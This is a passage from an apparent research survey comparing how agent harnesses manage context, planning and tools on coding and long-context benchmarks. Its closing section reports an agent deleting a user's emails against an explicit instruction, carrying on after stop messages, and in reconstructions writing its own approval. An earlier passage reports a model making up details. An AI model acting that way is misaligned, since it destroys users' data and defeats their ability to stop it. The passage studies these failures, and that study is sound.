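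Chen and colleagues report that four methods that didn't involve training the model helped little or did harm. All four tried to make the model wait before answering, either by instructing it to or by using a judge that blocked early answers. None removed old answers or rewrote the request, so the comparison doesn't show that training beats context management. The models were also small and older than the ones most people now use. The simulated user was cooperative, although one trained model did about as well when the user stated a wrong value and later corrected it.

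### Choosing what to remove

Removing every old answer is easy to implement, but as with revision, whether it helps depends on how often the model is already right. If the edit that rescued 51% of failures and spoiled 15% of successes had those rates everywhere, it would raise the success rate of any model that succeeds less than about 78% of the time (0.51 ÷ (0.51 + 0.15), using unrounded rates) and lower the rest. A model that succeeds 90% of the time would gain about 5 percentage points from rescued failures and lose about 13 from spoiled successes. The rates surely vary by model and task, as the opposite results for software tools and programming show, so a developer would have to measure them.

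As with revision, a reliable test avoids this trade-off. Users can also start over manually. Laban and colleagues suggest that users ask the model to combine all the requirements into one instruction, then paste that instruction into a new conversation.

When no test is available, removing only the harmful answers would be better in principle, but nobody has a dependable way to identify them. In the one-at-a-time experiment, the effect of replacing an answer had almost no relation to its distance from the end of the conversation (a correlation of −0.005) or to the attention Qwen3-14B gave it. Huang and colleagues trained a classifier to predict when GPT-5.2 would need its old answers. Using the classifier preserved over 99% of the full history's performance but still took 87% of the tokens, and its predictions were only moderately accurate.

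Simple rules may do better for now. A harness can reasonably drop old answers when the user starts a new request, and replace them with a short summary when the conversation continues. But summaries don't suit every task. On split tasks, Liu and colleagues found that summarizing raised GPT-4o-mini's average only from 53.6 to 54.7, and lowered its score on database queries from 52.5 to 44.9. Summaries for agents must also record what the agent has done, which makes compaction harder than shortening a chat.

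## What happens when harness components are varied one at a time

To find out which part of a harness matters, a developer has to change one part and leave the rest alone. Fan and colleagues ran the most direct test of this kind, building a harness with a fixed loop and varying its context management, planner and tools.

They used four open-weight models, which anyone can download: three sizes of NVIDIA's Nemotron-3, with 30, 120 and 550 billion parameters, and Mistral-Medium-3.5, with 128 billion. Each model attempted 500 software issues from SWE-bench Verified and the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. They ran each model on each benchmark in 22 settings. Twenty of these combined one of five context policies with one of four window sizes, one removed the planner, and one removed most of the tools. Across the eight pairs of model and benchmark, that makes 176 settings.

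### Five context policies

| Policy | What the harness does as the history grows |
|---|---|
| None | Ends the run with an error when the history outgrows the window |
| Elision | Replaces old tool results with stubs at 85% of the usable window |
| Elision with recall | The same, but saves the originals and lets the model retrieve them |
| Summary | Replaces the older history with a summary at 85% |
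| Staged | Elides with recall at 60%, and summarizes at 85% if that wasn't enough |

The staged policy combines the other methods. At every turn the harness goes through these steps:

1. It adds the latest reasoning, action and result to the history. If the model has asked for a saved result, the harness puts that back too.
2. It sets aside what must stay word for word. This is the system prompt and task description at the start, and the most recent turns at the end (about 30% of the usable window, and never fewer than two turns). Only the middle can change.
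3. If the history has reached 60% of the usable window, it saves each bulky tool result in the middle and leaves a stub in its place.
4. If the history is still at 85% or more, it has the model summarize the oldest part of the middle, and puts the summary right after the task description.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the usable window is 100,000 tokens and the history reaches 62,000. The opening takes up 4,000, the recent turns 30,000, and the middle 28,000, of which 20,000 are old file contents and test output. Elision cuts the history to a little over 42,000 tokens. As the agent continues, its reasoning and tool requests build up in the middle, and elision doesn't remove them. When the history eventually reaches 85,000 tokens, a summary replaces some of the model's own words for the first time.

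### What context management added

Fan and colleagues measured the value of context management as the average success rate of the four managed policies minus the success rate with no management. These are the gains in percentage points, averaged over the four models:

| Window (tokens) | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 35.7 | 9.5 |
| 64,000 | 15.9 | 7.5 |
| 96,000 | 5.5 | 4.8 |
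| 128,000 | 2.7 | 2.8 |

With a 32,000-token window, Nemotron-3 550B solved 51.4% to 58.4% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified under the four context-management policies. The average was 54.75%, which is 48.35 points higher than the 6.4% it solved without management. At 128,000 tokens, the managed average was 66.05% and the unmanaged rate was 59.8%, a gain of 6.25 points. The larger window raised the managed average by about 11 points and the unmanaged rate by about 53.

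Overflow explains most of this. Without management, 78.7% of the SWE-bench runs overflowed at 32,000 tokens and 8.7% did at 128,000. With management none did, at any size. A rough calculation suggests how little is left for anything else to explain. At 32,000 tokens the unmanaged agents solved about 10% of the issues, and only 21.3% of their runs avoided overflow. If no overflowing run succeeded, the runs that fitted succeeded about 47% of the time. The managed agents solved 45.6% of all issues. So the results look as if management simply let the other runs finish, after which they did about as well as the rest. (The overflowing tasks were probably harder, so there may be a little room for a second benefit.)

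The agents' behaviour fits this too. GPT-5.5 labelled each turn by its purpose, such as finding the bug, fixing it or verifying the fix, and agreed with human labels about 94% of the time. At 32,000 tokens, the median unmanaged run lasted 20 to 30 turns, depending on the model, and most runs ended while the agent was still looking for the bug. Managed runs lasted 50 to 180 turns and went through the same kinds of work in much the same order. At 128,000 tokens, the median run of Nemotron-3 550B lasted 70 to 74 turns under every policy.

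The choice among the managed policies hardly affected success, but it did affect cost. On SWE-bench Verified at 32,000 tokens, their average success rates ranged from 44.9% to 46.3%. The staged policy was the cheapest on average at every window size, because early elision needs no extra model call and often makes a summary unnecessary. Elision alone kept the context close to full, so every call was expensive. For Nemotron-3 550B at 32,000 tokens, elision alone cost $2.57 per issue, the staged policy $1.45, and summaries alone $1.25.

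Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, found the same dependence on window size with a different harness. Once the context is half full, this harness shortens older tool results by fixed rules, keeping the beginning and end of each. It also reacts to repeated or stalled work and blocks some predictable command errors, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of context management. On 169 SWE-bench issues, these features together raised the number that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved from 43 to 72 with a window of about 20,000 tokens, and from 76 to 87 with about 43,000. With 262,000 tokens, the model solved 102 issues without the features and 101 with them.

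Context management can also lower scores when the context window has plenty of room. Hu and colleagues started with the minimal mini-SWE-agent and added five components, one at a time, on the tasks that ask for a whole program. Adding the context management component lowered the score by 4.86 points for Qwen3.7-Max and 3.85 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They suggest that compression removed requirements and details that the agent needed later.

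But their budget was 350,000 tokens, and dividing their token counts by the number of steps gives only about 38,000 tokens per step for Qwen3.7-Max without the module, so most runs probably never came near the limit. A more likely cause is another part of the module, which immediately moves any oversized tool result to a file and leaves only a short preview. Runs with the module were also 41% to 62% shorter, so the agents may have stopped before they had explored enough. Either way, it is sensible to leave the context alone until it is getting full, as the staged policy does.

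### Why models rarely asked for elided text

The models hardly ever used recall, the option to retrieve a saved result. In 36 of the 64 context settings that offered it, no agent used it. Agents averaged 0.54 recalls per task at 32,000 tokens and 0.007 at 128,000. Recall beat plain elision in 15 of 32 matched comparisons, lost in 14 and tied in 3. Nemotron-3 30B used recall most, on Terminal-Bench at the smallest window, where it retrieved about four results per task and scored 3.4 points lower than with plain elision.

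Old tool results may still be useful, but a coding agent can usually reread the file or rerun the command instead, and the models were told this in the recall tool's description.

Lencevicius (2026), in *When the Harness Decides Success*, tested what happens when an agent can't recover a fact that has left its context window. The agent saw a fact, went through enough routine steps to push it out of a 24,000-token window, and then had to choose the fact from ten options. In half the episodes it could look the fact up again. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, a low-cost reasoning model, succeeded in 200 of 200 episodes with a lookup and in 15 of 200 without one, which is about what guessing would give. With the full history in context, it got all of them right. Claude Haiku 5.5 succeeded in 200 episodes with a lookup and in none without one, because it declined to guess.

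The failures are unsurprising, since the harness had deleted the answer. Adding a lookup fully restored success. However, the shortened context cost about four times as much as the full history for gpt-6-luna, despite using fewer tokens, because dropping old turns keeps the provider from reusing its earlier computation.

Lencevicius also tried a sentence inviting gpt-6-luna to repeat anything worth carrying forward. Success without a lookup rose from 7.5% to 28.5%. The model used the fact whenever it was in its notes, but it was there in only 21.5% of episodes, so the hard part seems to be choosing what to write down.

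An agent often can't look up its own conclusions either, such as the rules it has worked out for an ARC-AGI-3 game. Lencevicius ran Gemini 3.8 Flash on four of these games and changed the benchmark's own harness in steps:

| What happens to old turns | Invitation to take notes | Earlier reasoning sent back | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harness drops them | Yes | No | 9.24 |
| A summary replaces them | Yes | No | 63.08 |
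| A summary replaces them | No | No | 36.32 |
| A summary replaces them | No | Yes | 71.83 |

Only the first step makes a large enough difference to trust. Each score rests on one counted run per game, and two runs of the first configuration on the same game scored 58.17 and 18.11. Counting the better run would still leave a gain of about 44 points from summaries. The third score is much less reliable, because it would be 49.67 if an earlier run of one game counted instead of its replacement. The benchmark's two standard harnesses were also already known to differ a lot on these four games.

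### Planning

Planning helped the weakest model and made the two strongest cheaper to run. With a 128,000-token window and the staged policy, the planner raised the success rate of Nemotron-3 30B on SWE-bench Verified from 13.6% to 25.2%. Without the planner, the median run lasted five turns, and 68.6% of runs ended without any edit to the code, compared with 27.8% with it. The planner may have worked mainly by keeping the model from ending runs too early. A plain instruction to keep going might do the same, but Fan and colleagues didn't test one.

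The planner lowered success slightly for Nemotron-3 550B and Mistral, by 2.0 and 0.4 points, and cut the cost per issue by 30% and 32%. Most of the turns it saved were checks that came after the fix. For the 120-billion-parameter model, success on the same issues fell by 2.6 points and the cost rose. Hu and colleagues found small gains from a similar to-do list for both of their models, so such a planner probably makes little difference to how many tasks a capable model solves.

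### Tools

In the bash-only setting, the model had to do everything through a command line. The full set also offered separate tools for reading, searching and editing files. Fan and colleagues point out that they changed several things at once, because the instructions also differ and the automatic syntax check runs only after edits made with the editing tools, so bash-only agents worked without it.

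The effects were large and went in both directions:

- *Nemotron-3 30B* lost 15.0 points on SWE-bench Verified and 10.1 on Terminal-Bench when it had only bash. It kept requesting tools that didn't exist, and such requests ended 66% of its Terminal-Bench runs.
- *Nemotron-3 550B* gained 3.6 and 5.6 points, and its costs fell by 53% and 30%. It packed several operations into one command.
- *Mistral* lost 23.2 points on SWE-bench Verified but gained 6.7 on Terminal-Bench. With bash alone, 32.8% of its SWE-bench runs ended without an edit, against 1.2% with the full set.

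Mistral's tool use probably explains the reversal. When it had every tool, it used bash for 71.9% of its actions on Terminal-Bench and 40.4% on SWE-bench, so removing the other tools took away much less of what it used on Terminal-Bench than on SWE-bench.

Commercial agents seem less sensitive to harness changes. Yang, Yu and Desell (2026), in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, ran Claude Code and Codex on 100 software issues and a set of computing tasks with three tool sets: their normal tools, bash plus a few tools for reading, and a single tool for running code. Pass rates for the three sets stayed within three points of each other, but costs changed. On the software issues, the single tool was 19.9% cheaper than the cheapest alternative for Codex and 14.4% more expensive for Claude Code, though the Claude Code difference could be due to chance.

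A component's effect also depends on the kind of work. Hu and colleagues found that file tools added 4.57 and 3.54 points when their two models had to write whole programs. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) reports that the gain from bash over ready-made tools on office tasks was larger on one benchmark than on another.

### How the components compare

The next table compares the three components. Each figure is the success rate with the component minus the rate without it, in percentage points. The context columns use the average of the four managed policies.

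| Model and benchmark | Context, 32,000 | Context, 128,000 | Planner, 128,000 | Full tools, 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 30B, SWE-bench | +12.2 | +0.2 | +11.6 | +15.0 |
| Nemotron 120B, SWE-bench | +30.4 | +4.2 | −2.6 | +1.6 |
| Nemotron 550B, SWE-bench | +48.4 | +6.3 | −2.0 | −3.6 |
| Mistral, SWE-bench | +51.8 | +0.3 | −0.4 | +23.2 |
| Nemotron 30B, Terminal-Bench | +6.2 | +2.0 | +4.5 | +10.1 |
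| Nemotron 120B, Terminal-Bench | +6.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | +4.5 |
| Nemotron 550B, Terminal-Bench | +6.3 | +5.9 | −1.1 | −5.6 |
| Mistral, Terminal-Bench | +18.8 | +3.4 | −2.2 | −6.7 |

Fan and colleagues varied the planner and the tools only at 128,000 tokens, so a fair comparison uses the last three columns and leaves out the first, which makes context management look by far the most important. In those three columns, the choice of tools had the largest effect in five of the eight rows, context management in three, and the planner in none.

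Averaging across models would hide much of this variation. On Terminal-Bench, the full tool set changed every model's score by at least 4.5 points, but some scores rose and others fell, so the average change was only about half a point.

The baselines aren't equivalent either. Bash alone is a working interface, but a run without context management crashes when the window is full. Some real harnesses, including mini-SWE-agent, work this way, so the comparison isn't artificial. But the first column measures the harm from crashing more than the benefit of a well-chosen context.

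Many of the smaller figures could be chance, because each setting ran only once. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites an experiment in which ten runs of one unchanged agent on SWE-bench Verified differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. By that standard, the planner's effect on the three larger models can't be distinguished from zero. Mistral's loss of 23.2 points without the full tools is clearly too large to be chance, but its gain of 6.7 points on Terminal-Bench is only six tasks and could be.

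### What changing one thing at a time can miss

A component's effect may depend on which others are present. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that removing a component shows its effect only in the configuration it was removed from. For example, tool descriptions take up tokens before the agent starts work. This hardly matters with a 128,000-token context but might matter a good deal with a 32,000-token one. Nobody tested the smaller tool set at 32,000 tokens.

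Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, avoided this limitation by testing all 32 combinations of five components on short questions. Most of the components were only instructions in the prompt. Ten repetitions with Llama 3.1 8B, on questions that need several facts, show the planning instruction doing more damage the more company it had (scores run from 0 to 1 and measure overlap with the correct answer):

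| Already in the prompt | Score | Score with planning added |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | 0.233 | 0.222 |
| Tools and structured reasoning | 0.215 | 0.181 |
| Tools, structured reasoning and reflection | 0.220 | 0.170 |

Planning would have looked harmless if Liu had tested it only with tools and no other components. But on Claude Haiku 4.5, all the combinations Liu tried scored within a quarter of a point of each other (out of 100), so this kind of interference may fade in better models. The questions took at most four steps and did not test the limits of the context window.

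Components also interact on long tasks. Hu and colleagues got their best scores with all five components switched on, which added 7.37 and 6.21 points, even though the context module lowered scores when used alone. They didn't test the other four without it. Those four may have scored even higher without the module, or it may become useful once extra tools and subagents produce more text.

A result from one harness depends partly on that harness. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares a fixed test setup to a wind tunnel, where engineers can measure the difference between two wings precisely, but only under the tunnel's conditions. Fan and colleagues tested one planner and one set of thresholds, so their results have the same limit.

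### Whether contamination played any part

The running-sum experiments isolated context contamination by comparing histories of about the same length with different error rates, but none of the 176 settings isolates it. Unmanaged runs in these settings ended when they grew too long, so there was no long, messy history to compare with a long, clean one.

Comparing elision with summaries comes closest to testing whether a model's own earlier text harms its later work, because only summaries remove that text. If the harm were serious, summaries should score clearly higher. Averaged over models and window sizes, they scored 0.6 points higher on each benchmark, which is well within the noise. This is only weak evidence that such contamination was a minor problem on these tasks, because the known drawbacks of summaries could have offset any benefit from removing errors.

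In the ARC-AGI-3 games, the model scored higher when its earlier reasoning was sent back to it, whereas contamination alone would predict a lower score. However, this increase depends on the unreliable third score, and the earlier reasoning also included whatever the model had worked out about the rules.

But overflow can't explain one of Lewis's results. On FeatureBench, a set of harder programming tasks, the package raised the average share of required tests that the agent fixed from 23.9% to 30.7%, even though fewer than 1% of runs filled the 262,000-token window. The number of tasks the agent completed stayed at five. The gain might have come from shortening old results, which left less text to distract the model, or from the reminders about stalled work. The runs with and without the package also used different versions of the software.

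### The strongest closed models

Fan and colleagues tested no closed model, and their best success rate on SWE-bench Verified was 69.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 93% to 95% of 391 issues in all three harnesses that Liu and Han compared, including mini-SWE-agent, which doesn't manage its context at all. That set left out the hardest issues. With such a capable model and such a large context window, context management had little room to improve results on this benchmark.

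Feedback may still matter. *Harness Engineering for Software Engineering via Modular Executable Dev-Primitives* (2026) removed parts of a harness called HERMES one at a time. Removing what it calls diagnosis feedback cost the most:

| Model | SWE-bench, full harness | SWE-bench, without diagnosis feedback | Terminal-Bench, full harness | Terminal-Bench, without diagnosis feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
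| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.0 | 92.6 | 51.8 | 41.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.8 | 80.6 | 35.8 | 26.7 |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than Claude Sonnet 5 throughout but lost about as much without the feedback, so a better model didn't make the feedback unnecessary. The losses were larger on the benchmark where both models failed more often, as one would expect if feedback is useful mainly when there are mistakes to correct. But HERMES was built around these parts, and an agent designed to work without such feedback might lose less.

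## How context policies compare on tasks that outgrow the window

Context management helped Fan and colleagues' coding agents mainly by preventing overflow, but those agents could easily reread a file. Tasks with more to read are a better test of whether a well-chosen context has other benefits, and whether a fixed rule or the model should decide what stays in it.

### Enlarging the environment

*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) has 15 tasks whose instructions stay the same while the environment grows. In one, the agent has to find every final exam mentioned on a course website or in emails and list them in a spreadsheet. A generator sets how many courses, announcements and irrelevant messages the simulated website and mailbox contain. An environment's size is the number of tokens an agent would need to read, which a script measures by calling the tools and collecting their output.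 Each task has five random versions at each of seven sizes, which makes 75 runs per size.

These are the success rates with the basic loop of acting and reading the result, in per cent:

| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0 | 84.0 | 34.0 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.0 | 60.0 | 38.7 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0 | 40.0 | 21.3 | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78.7 | 61.3 | 10.7 | 6.7 |

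The decline is partly due to the extra work in a larger environment, as well as the longer context. A website with more courses has more exams to record correctly in the final spreadsheet. Agents also stopped too early. In a shop with over 200 products, one agent fetched the first 100, found none that met the criteria and finished. Beyond 96,000 tokens, most models stopped making more tool calls even though there was more to read.

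Newer systems do far better. The system in *Context as an Environment* (Lin, Ang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the whole history outside the context and lets the model search it by writing programs. With Qwen3.8-Max, it succeeded on 86.7% of the tasks at 256,000 tokens. The best earlier published result was 49.3%, but that came from a different model, so the gap doesn't measure what the new design contributed.

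### Gains that overflow can't explain

Zeng and colleagues also tried six additions to the basic loop at 128,000 tokens:

| Addition | DeepSeek V3.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7 | 21.3 | 38.7 |
| Clearing old tool results | 12.0 | 24.0 | 40.0 |
| Clearing old reasoning | 12.0 | 28.0 | 37.3 |
| Compaction | 13.3 | 24.0 | 36.0 |
| Showing how much context remains | 4.0 | 33.3 | 41.3 |
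| Files for notes | 8.0 | 30.7 | 44.0 |
| Calling tools from code | 24.0 | 30.7 | 49.3 |

One task is worth 1.3 points, so clearing and compaction changed GPT-5.2's result by two tasks at most. Calling tools from code helped all three models. Here the model writes a program that uses the tools, and only the program's final output enters the context. The program also controls the sequence of tool calls, so a loop will fetch every page of a catalogue where the model might have stopped after one.

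Preventing overflow can't explain Gemini's gains, because its window holds about a million tokens and its runs without any addition averaged 101,000. Showing the agent how much space remains and giving it files for notes don't remove anything from the context, and both made Gemini's runs longer. These two additions may have helped by getting the agent to explore more rather than by giving it a cleaner context.

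In *TRACER* (2026), simple deletion helped little on the same benchmark. Runs succeeded 39% of the time with a recency-based rule, 37% with everything kept, and almost never with uniform truncation. The benefit of a policy also depends on the task. In *LoHoSearch* (2026), discarding the whole search history near the context limit and verifying answers before submitting them added 14.0 points on an established web-search benchmark but only 6.8 on a harder one.

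### Claude in the Claude Agent framework

Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 34.0% of the tasks when Zeng and colleagues ran it directly and on 26.7% inside Claude Agent, Anthropic's own framework. The comparison changes the whole harness, since Claude Agent adds compaction, semantic search and subagents. From the trajectories, the researchers concluded that the framework encouraged the model to use features it handled badly in an unfamiliar environment. On the course-website tasks, the model started many subagents to collect details of quizzes and assignments but didn't give them the tools they needed. Their failed attempts filled the context with irrelevant material. The model then had to do the work itself, and eventually made up some of the details.

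This is a useful warning because subagents are supposed to keep the main agent's context clean. But the difference is only five or six tasks out of 75, and the explanation comes from reading transcripts, not from rerunning the tasks without subagents. Another Anthropic feature did help. Claude scored 49.3% with the company's own version of calling tools from code and 40.0% with the researchers' version. The researchers suspect that Anthropic's version is closer to what Claude used in training.

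### Compressing a history that would have fitted

In *Beyond Token Savings*, Satish, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether shortening the context helps when it isn't at risk of overflowing. They ran three small open models in mini-SWE-agent on 100 software issues and 40 command-line tasks. Over nearly 35,000 runs, they compared 65 policies that differed in what they removed, when they removed it and how much. In the main comparison, compression began at a context length that 85% of uncompressed runs exceeded, only about 15,000 tokens for Qwen3.5.

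The table shows the share of software issues solved, in per cent:

| Policy | Qwen3.5-35B | Devstral Small 2 | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 53.0 | 55.7 | 41.0 |
| Clear old tool results at the threshold | 53.7 | 53.0 | 38.7 |
| Clear old tool results after every step | 51.3 | 38.7 | 41.3 |
| Drop the oldest messages | 44.3 | 55.7 | 38.3 |
| Summarize the whole history | 42.0 | 52.7 | 28.3 |
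| Best of the 12 policies | 53.7 | 57.0 | 41.3 |

The best policy for each model beat no compression by only 0.3 to 1.3 points, which could easily be chance. On the command-line tasks, 11 of the 12 policies lowered Qwen's success rate by 5 to 13 points. As with summaries in the earlier coding tests, deleting a model's old mistakes brought no visible benefit, though the policies also removed useful material.

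Some ways of compressing were clearly less harmful than others. Keeping recent turns word for word, instead of summarizing everything, raised success on the software issues by 6.7 to 8.7 points across the three models. Clearing tool results before writing a summary raised it by 7.7 to 9.7 points. Waiting longer to compress also helped Qwen. On a subset of 25 issues, raising the threshold from 10,000 to 20,000 tokens increased its success rate with full summaries from 50.7% to 62.7%.

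Similar averages can hide different results on individual tasks. Qwen solved 53 issues without compression. With clearing followed by a summary, it solved 52, losing eight of the original 53 and gaining seven others. Some of that difference would also appear between two batches of identical runs.

### Showing the model what fills its context

A fixed rule for trimming context has to discard text before anyone knows what the task will require. *Context Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on simple diagnostic tasks with a 32,000-token limit and found that summaries sometimes lost or invented details. It concludes that the model should control its own context.

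Models are poor at judging the size of their own context. Xu, Li and Zhang (2026), in *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers*, asked four models to estimate it during LOCA-bench runs, and the median error ranged from 43% to 84%. Their system, VISTA, gives each message and tool result an ID and adds a dashboard to the context. The dashboard lists every block's size, age and status, and the space remaining.

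The model can delete a block or archive it. Archiving moves the exact text to a file and leaves the file's location and a short summary written by the model. To restore archived text, the model reads all or part of the file with its ordinary tools. If the context exceeds the limit, the harness disables the task's tools until the model has made room.

They compared VISTA with fixed policies on two benchmarks. LOCA-bench used Gemini 3 Flash, a budget of 128,000 tokens and environments of the same size. BrowseComp-Plus, a set of research questions, used DeepSeek V4 Pro and a window of only 12,000 tokens. Within each column, every policy in the table had the same model, loop and budget:

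| Policy | LOCA-bench (75 tasks) | BrowseComp-Plus (150 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic loop, history cut when full | 22.7 | 39.3 |
| Clear old tool results | 26.7 | 42.7 |
| Mask old tool results | 28.0 | 38.0 |
| Archive automatically, allow recovery | 44.0 | 45.3 |
| VISTA without the dashboard | 37.3 | 50.0 |
| VISTA without recovery | 45.3 | 43.3 |
| VISTA | 50.7 | 58.0 |

On LOCA-bench, the basic loop solved 17 tasks, automatic archiving solved 33, and VISTA solved 38. Automatic archiving follows a fixed rule, so a fixed rule achieved most of the gain over the basic loop, and VISTA's five-task lead over automatic archiving could be chance. On BrowseComp-Plus, VISTA answered 19 more questions correctly than automatic archiving, which is better evidence for letting the model choose. But Xu and colleagues set the 12,000-token window so that early evidence would often disappear before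 the agent wrote its answer, and the methods' scores were much closer with larger windows.

The dashboard seems to matter because the model chooses poorly without information. Across the 75 LOCA-bench tasks, the model with the dashboard archived text 69 times instead of 255, restored it 105 times instead of 57, and used about half as many tokens. Rewording the instructions or changing the dashboard's format made little difference.

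VISTA's success rate fell as environments grew, but less than the basic loop's. From 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, VISTA's rate fell from 86.7% to 50.7%, while the basic loop's fell from 84.0% to 22.7%.

### The model, the rule and the instruction

*Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (Devoto, Vem and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches with newer models on 90 questions about US government finances. In the fixed version, the harness summarized the history when it reached 80% of the token budget and kept the ten most recent events. In the model-managed version, the model chose when and what to summarize, could retrieve the originals, and could see how full its context was. With a 32,000-token budget, GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy was 21% in the fixed version and 56% when it managed its own context.

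The gains shrank as budgets grew. On machine-learning competitions, they were much smaller and appeared only at the tightest budgets. The fixed rule may also have been a weak baseline, since ten long documents can fill much of a small window. Keeping fewer events might have narrowed the gap.

Claude Opus 5.5 edited its context in only 4% of tasks, and at small budgets it did worse than the fixed rule. When warned that its context was nearly full, it usually answered instead of making room. But the instructions told models to consider summarizing only at 85% of the budget. When Devoto and colleagues removed that sentence, Opus summarized regularly, typically starting at 16% of a 128,000-token budget. Acting early isn't always better, though, as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 8 points below the fixed rule without the sentence at budgets of 128,000 tokens or more.

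In *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), GLM-4.7-Flash answered 36.6% of web research questions correctly without compaction, 41.5% with summaries at a fixed threshold, and 41.0% when it chose freely when to compact. Accuracy reached 46.4% when the harness regularly asked the model to decide using a short list of conditions, such as compacting once a sub-question is resolved but not in the middle of a derivation. So some models need explicit conditions for deciding when to compact. The wording of the prompt also mattered in *Active Context Compression* (2026), where an insistent prompt saved 22.7% of tokens on five software issues and a milder one saved only 6%.

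### Saving tokens and saving money

A shorter context isn't always cheaper, because providers charge less for text they have already processed. Suppose such cached text costs a tenth of the normal price, and a harness shrinks a 100,000-token history to 20,000 new tokens. The next call costs as much as 20,000 fresh tokens, while leaving the history alone would have cost as much as 10,000. Later calls cost the equivalent of 2,000 instead of 10,000, so the change has paid for itself by the third call. A policy that rewrites the history at every call would pay double each time. If cached text costs a fortieth of the normal price, the change takes ten calls to pay off. (These figures leave out the cost of writing the summary.)

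The small open models show the same mismatch between token use and cost or time. In the tests by Satish and colleagues, policies that used about 60% as many tokens as no compression on software issues still cost 71% to 95% as much. On the command-line tasks, policies that used a third of the tokens could take 20% to 80% longer, partly because agents made more calls and had to wait for summaries.

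*CTXAgent* (Busch, Tacke and colleagues, 2026) measured the savings for seven recent commercial models in long chats that mixed programming exercises, scientific problems and facts to remember. Each model did the same sessions with and without two context tools. One replaced a finished stretch of work with a summary, and the other replaced individual tool results with short notes. The models received a paragraph of guidance to summarize at task boundaries, with a warning that every rewrite invalidates the cache.

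Claude Opus 5.5, which rarely edited its context under the 85% instruction, summarized it three or four times per session here. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol cost 16% to 58% less with the tools. Their scores fell by a few per cent in the ordinary sessions and rose in the hard ones, but there were only three sessions of each kind, so these changes could be due to chance.

The other models did less well. GPT-6 Astra completed 71 of 80 scientific steps with the tools and 76 without them. Claude Fable 5.1 saved almost no money in the ordinary sessions because its cached text costs a fortieth of the normal price. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Muse Wonder never wrote a summary.

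Without the tools, the context in the ordinary sessions grew to between 230,000 and 430,000 tokens, within a window of a million. These long histories were expensive, but the models still did about as well as possible on the exercises and the questions about earlier facts.

Busch and colleagues also compared whole harnesses. In the ordinary sessions, Opus 5.5 cost 34% less in their harness than in Claude Code with a 200,000-token window, with similar success. In a 212-turn session, however, GPT-6.1 Sol cost $12.14 in Codex and $26.29 in their harness, because it produced five times as many output tokens there, largely in long summaries. The harnesses in these comparisons differ in much more than their context policies.

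### Why agents restored text here but not in coding

VISTA's agent restored archived text 1.4 times per LOCA-bench task on average. The coding agents that Fan and colleagues tested almost never used recall. Several differences could explain this:

- *The task.* Rereading a file is cheap, but repeating a search through a large mailbox would bring all the bulk back.
- *The pressure.* Most coding histories fitted in the larger windows, so there was little to restore.
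- *The interface.* The coding harness chose what to remove, and its recall tool returned a whole stored result. VISTA's agent chose for itself, wrote its own summary, and could search the saved file for a single line.
- *The prompt.* VISTA's instructions presented managing the context as part of the job, whereas the recall tool's description pointed agents back to the files.
- *The model.* Under identical instructions, GPT-6.1 Sol reopened archived text after 19% of its summaries and DeepSeek V4 Pro after 3%, as Devoto and colleagues found.

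The results conflict less on whether restoring text improves success. Without recovery, VISTA completed four fewer of the 75 tasks on LOCA-bench, which could be chance, and correctly answered 22 fewer of the 150 questions on BrowseComp-Plus, where the window was tiny. Running Fan and colleagues' coding tasks with VISTA's dashboard and a 32,000-token window would show how much of the difference in the use of recovery comes from the interface.

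## Whether context or harness decides if an agent keeps to its limits

A summary can leave out a user's restriction and still contain everything the agent needs to finish its task. Success rates won't show the omission, because an agent that no longer waits for permission may complete the work just as well.

### The deleted inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs research on alignment and safety at Meta, asked the agent OpenClaw to review an email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. Yue added "don't action until I tell you to", but OpenClaw started deleting emails anyway. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, Yue explains that the instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost the instruction. Yue called this a "rookie mistake", according to a Fortune column (Ahmed, 2026).

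The lost instruction explains only part of what happened. Yue's screenshot shows the agent continuing after three new messages told it to stop. Yue had to run to the computer to stop it. Perhaps the harness didn't deliver the messages until the agent had finished its current run of commands.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed the situation with the open model gpt-oss-120b and an inbox of 460 emails. The user asked for suggestions and told the agent not to act yet. Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it into a summary using OpenClaw's prompt, and a scripted user wrote something like "Keep going." The researchers produced 20 summaries and continued from each with five wordings of that message, for 100 sessions in total.

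No agent deleted anything before compaction. Afterwards, agents deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had lost the restriction. Repeating the restriction right after the summary reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13. This comparison is the most informative, because the summary and the inbox were the same in both cases. Comparing behavior before and after compaction is less informative, because the agent was also at an earlier stage of the job before compaction, when deleting was a less obvious next step.

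The 13 remaining failures may have come from other damage in the summary. In one published case, the summary had changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them, so a restated rule would have conflicted with the summary's wrong description of the task. In some of the 13 sessions, the agent wrote its own approval, or asked for confirmation and deleted emails in the same step.

### How a rule about sending disappears

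Wang and colleagues also give a simpler example:

1. The user tells the agent never to send messages or emails, only to draft them.
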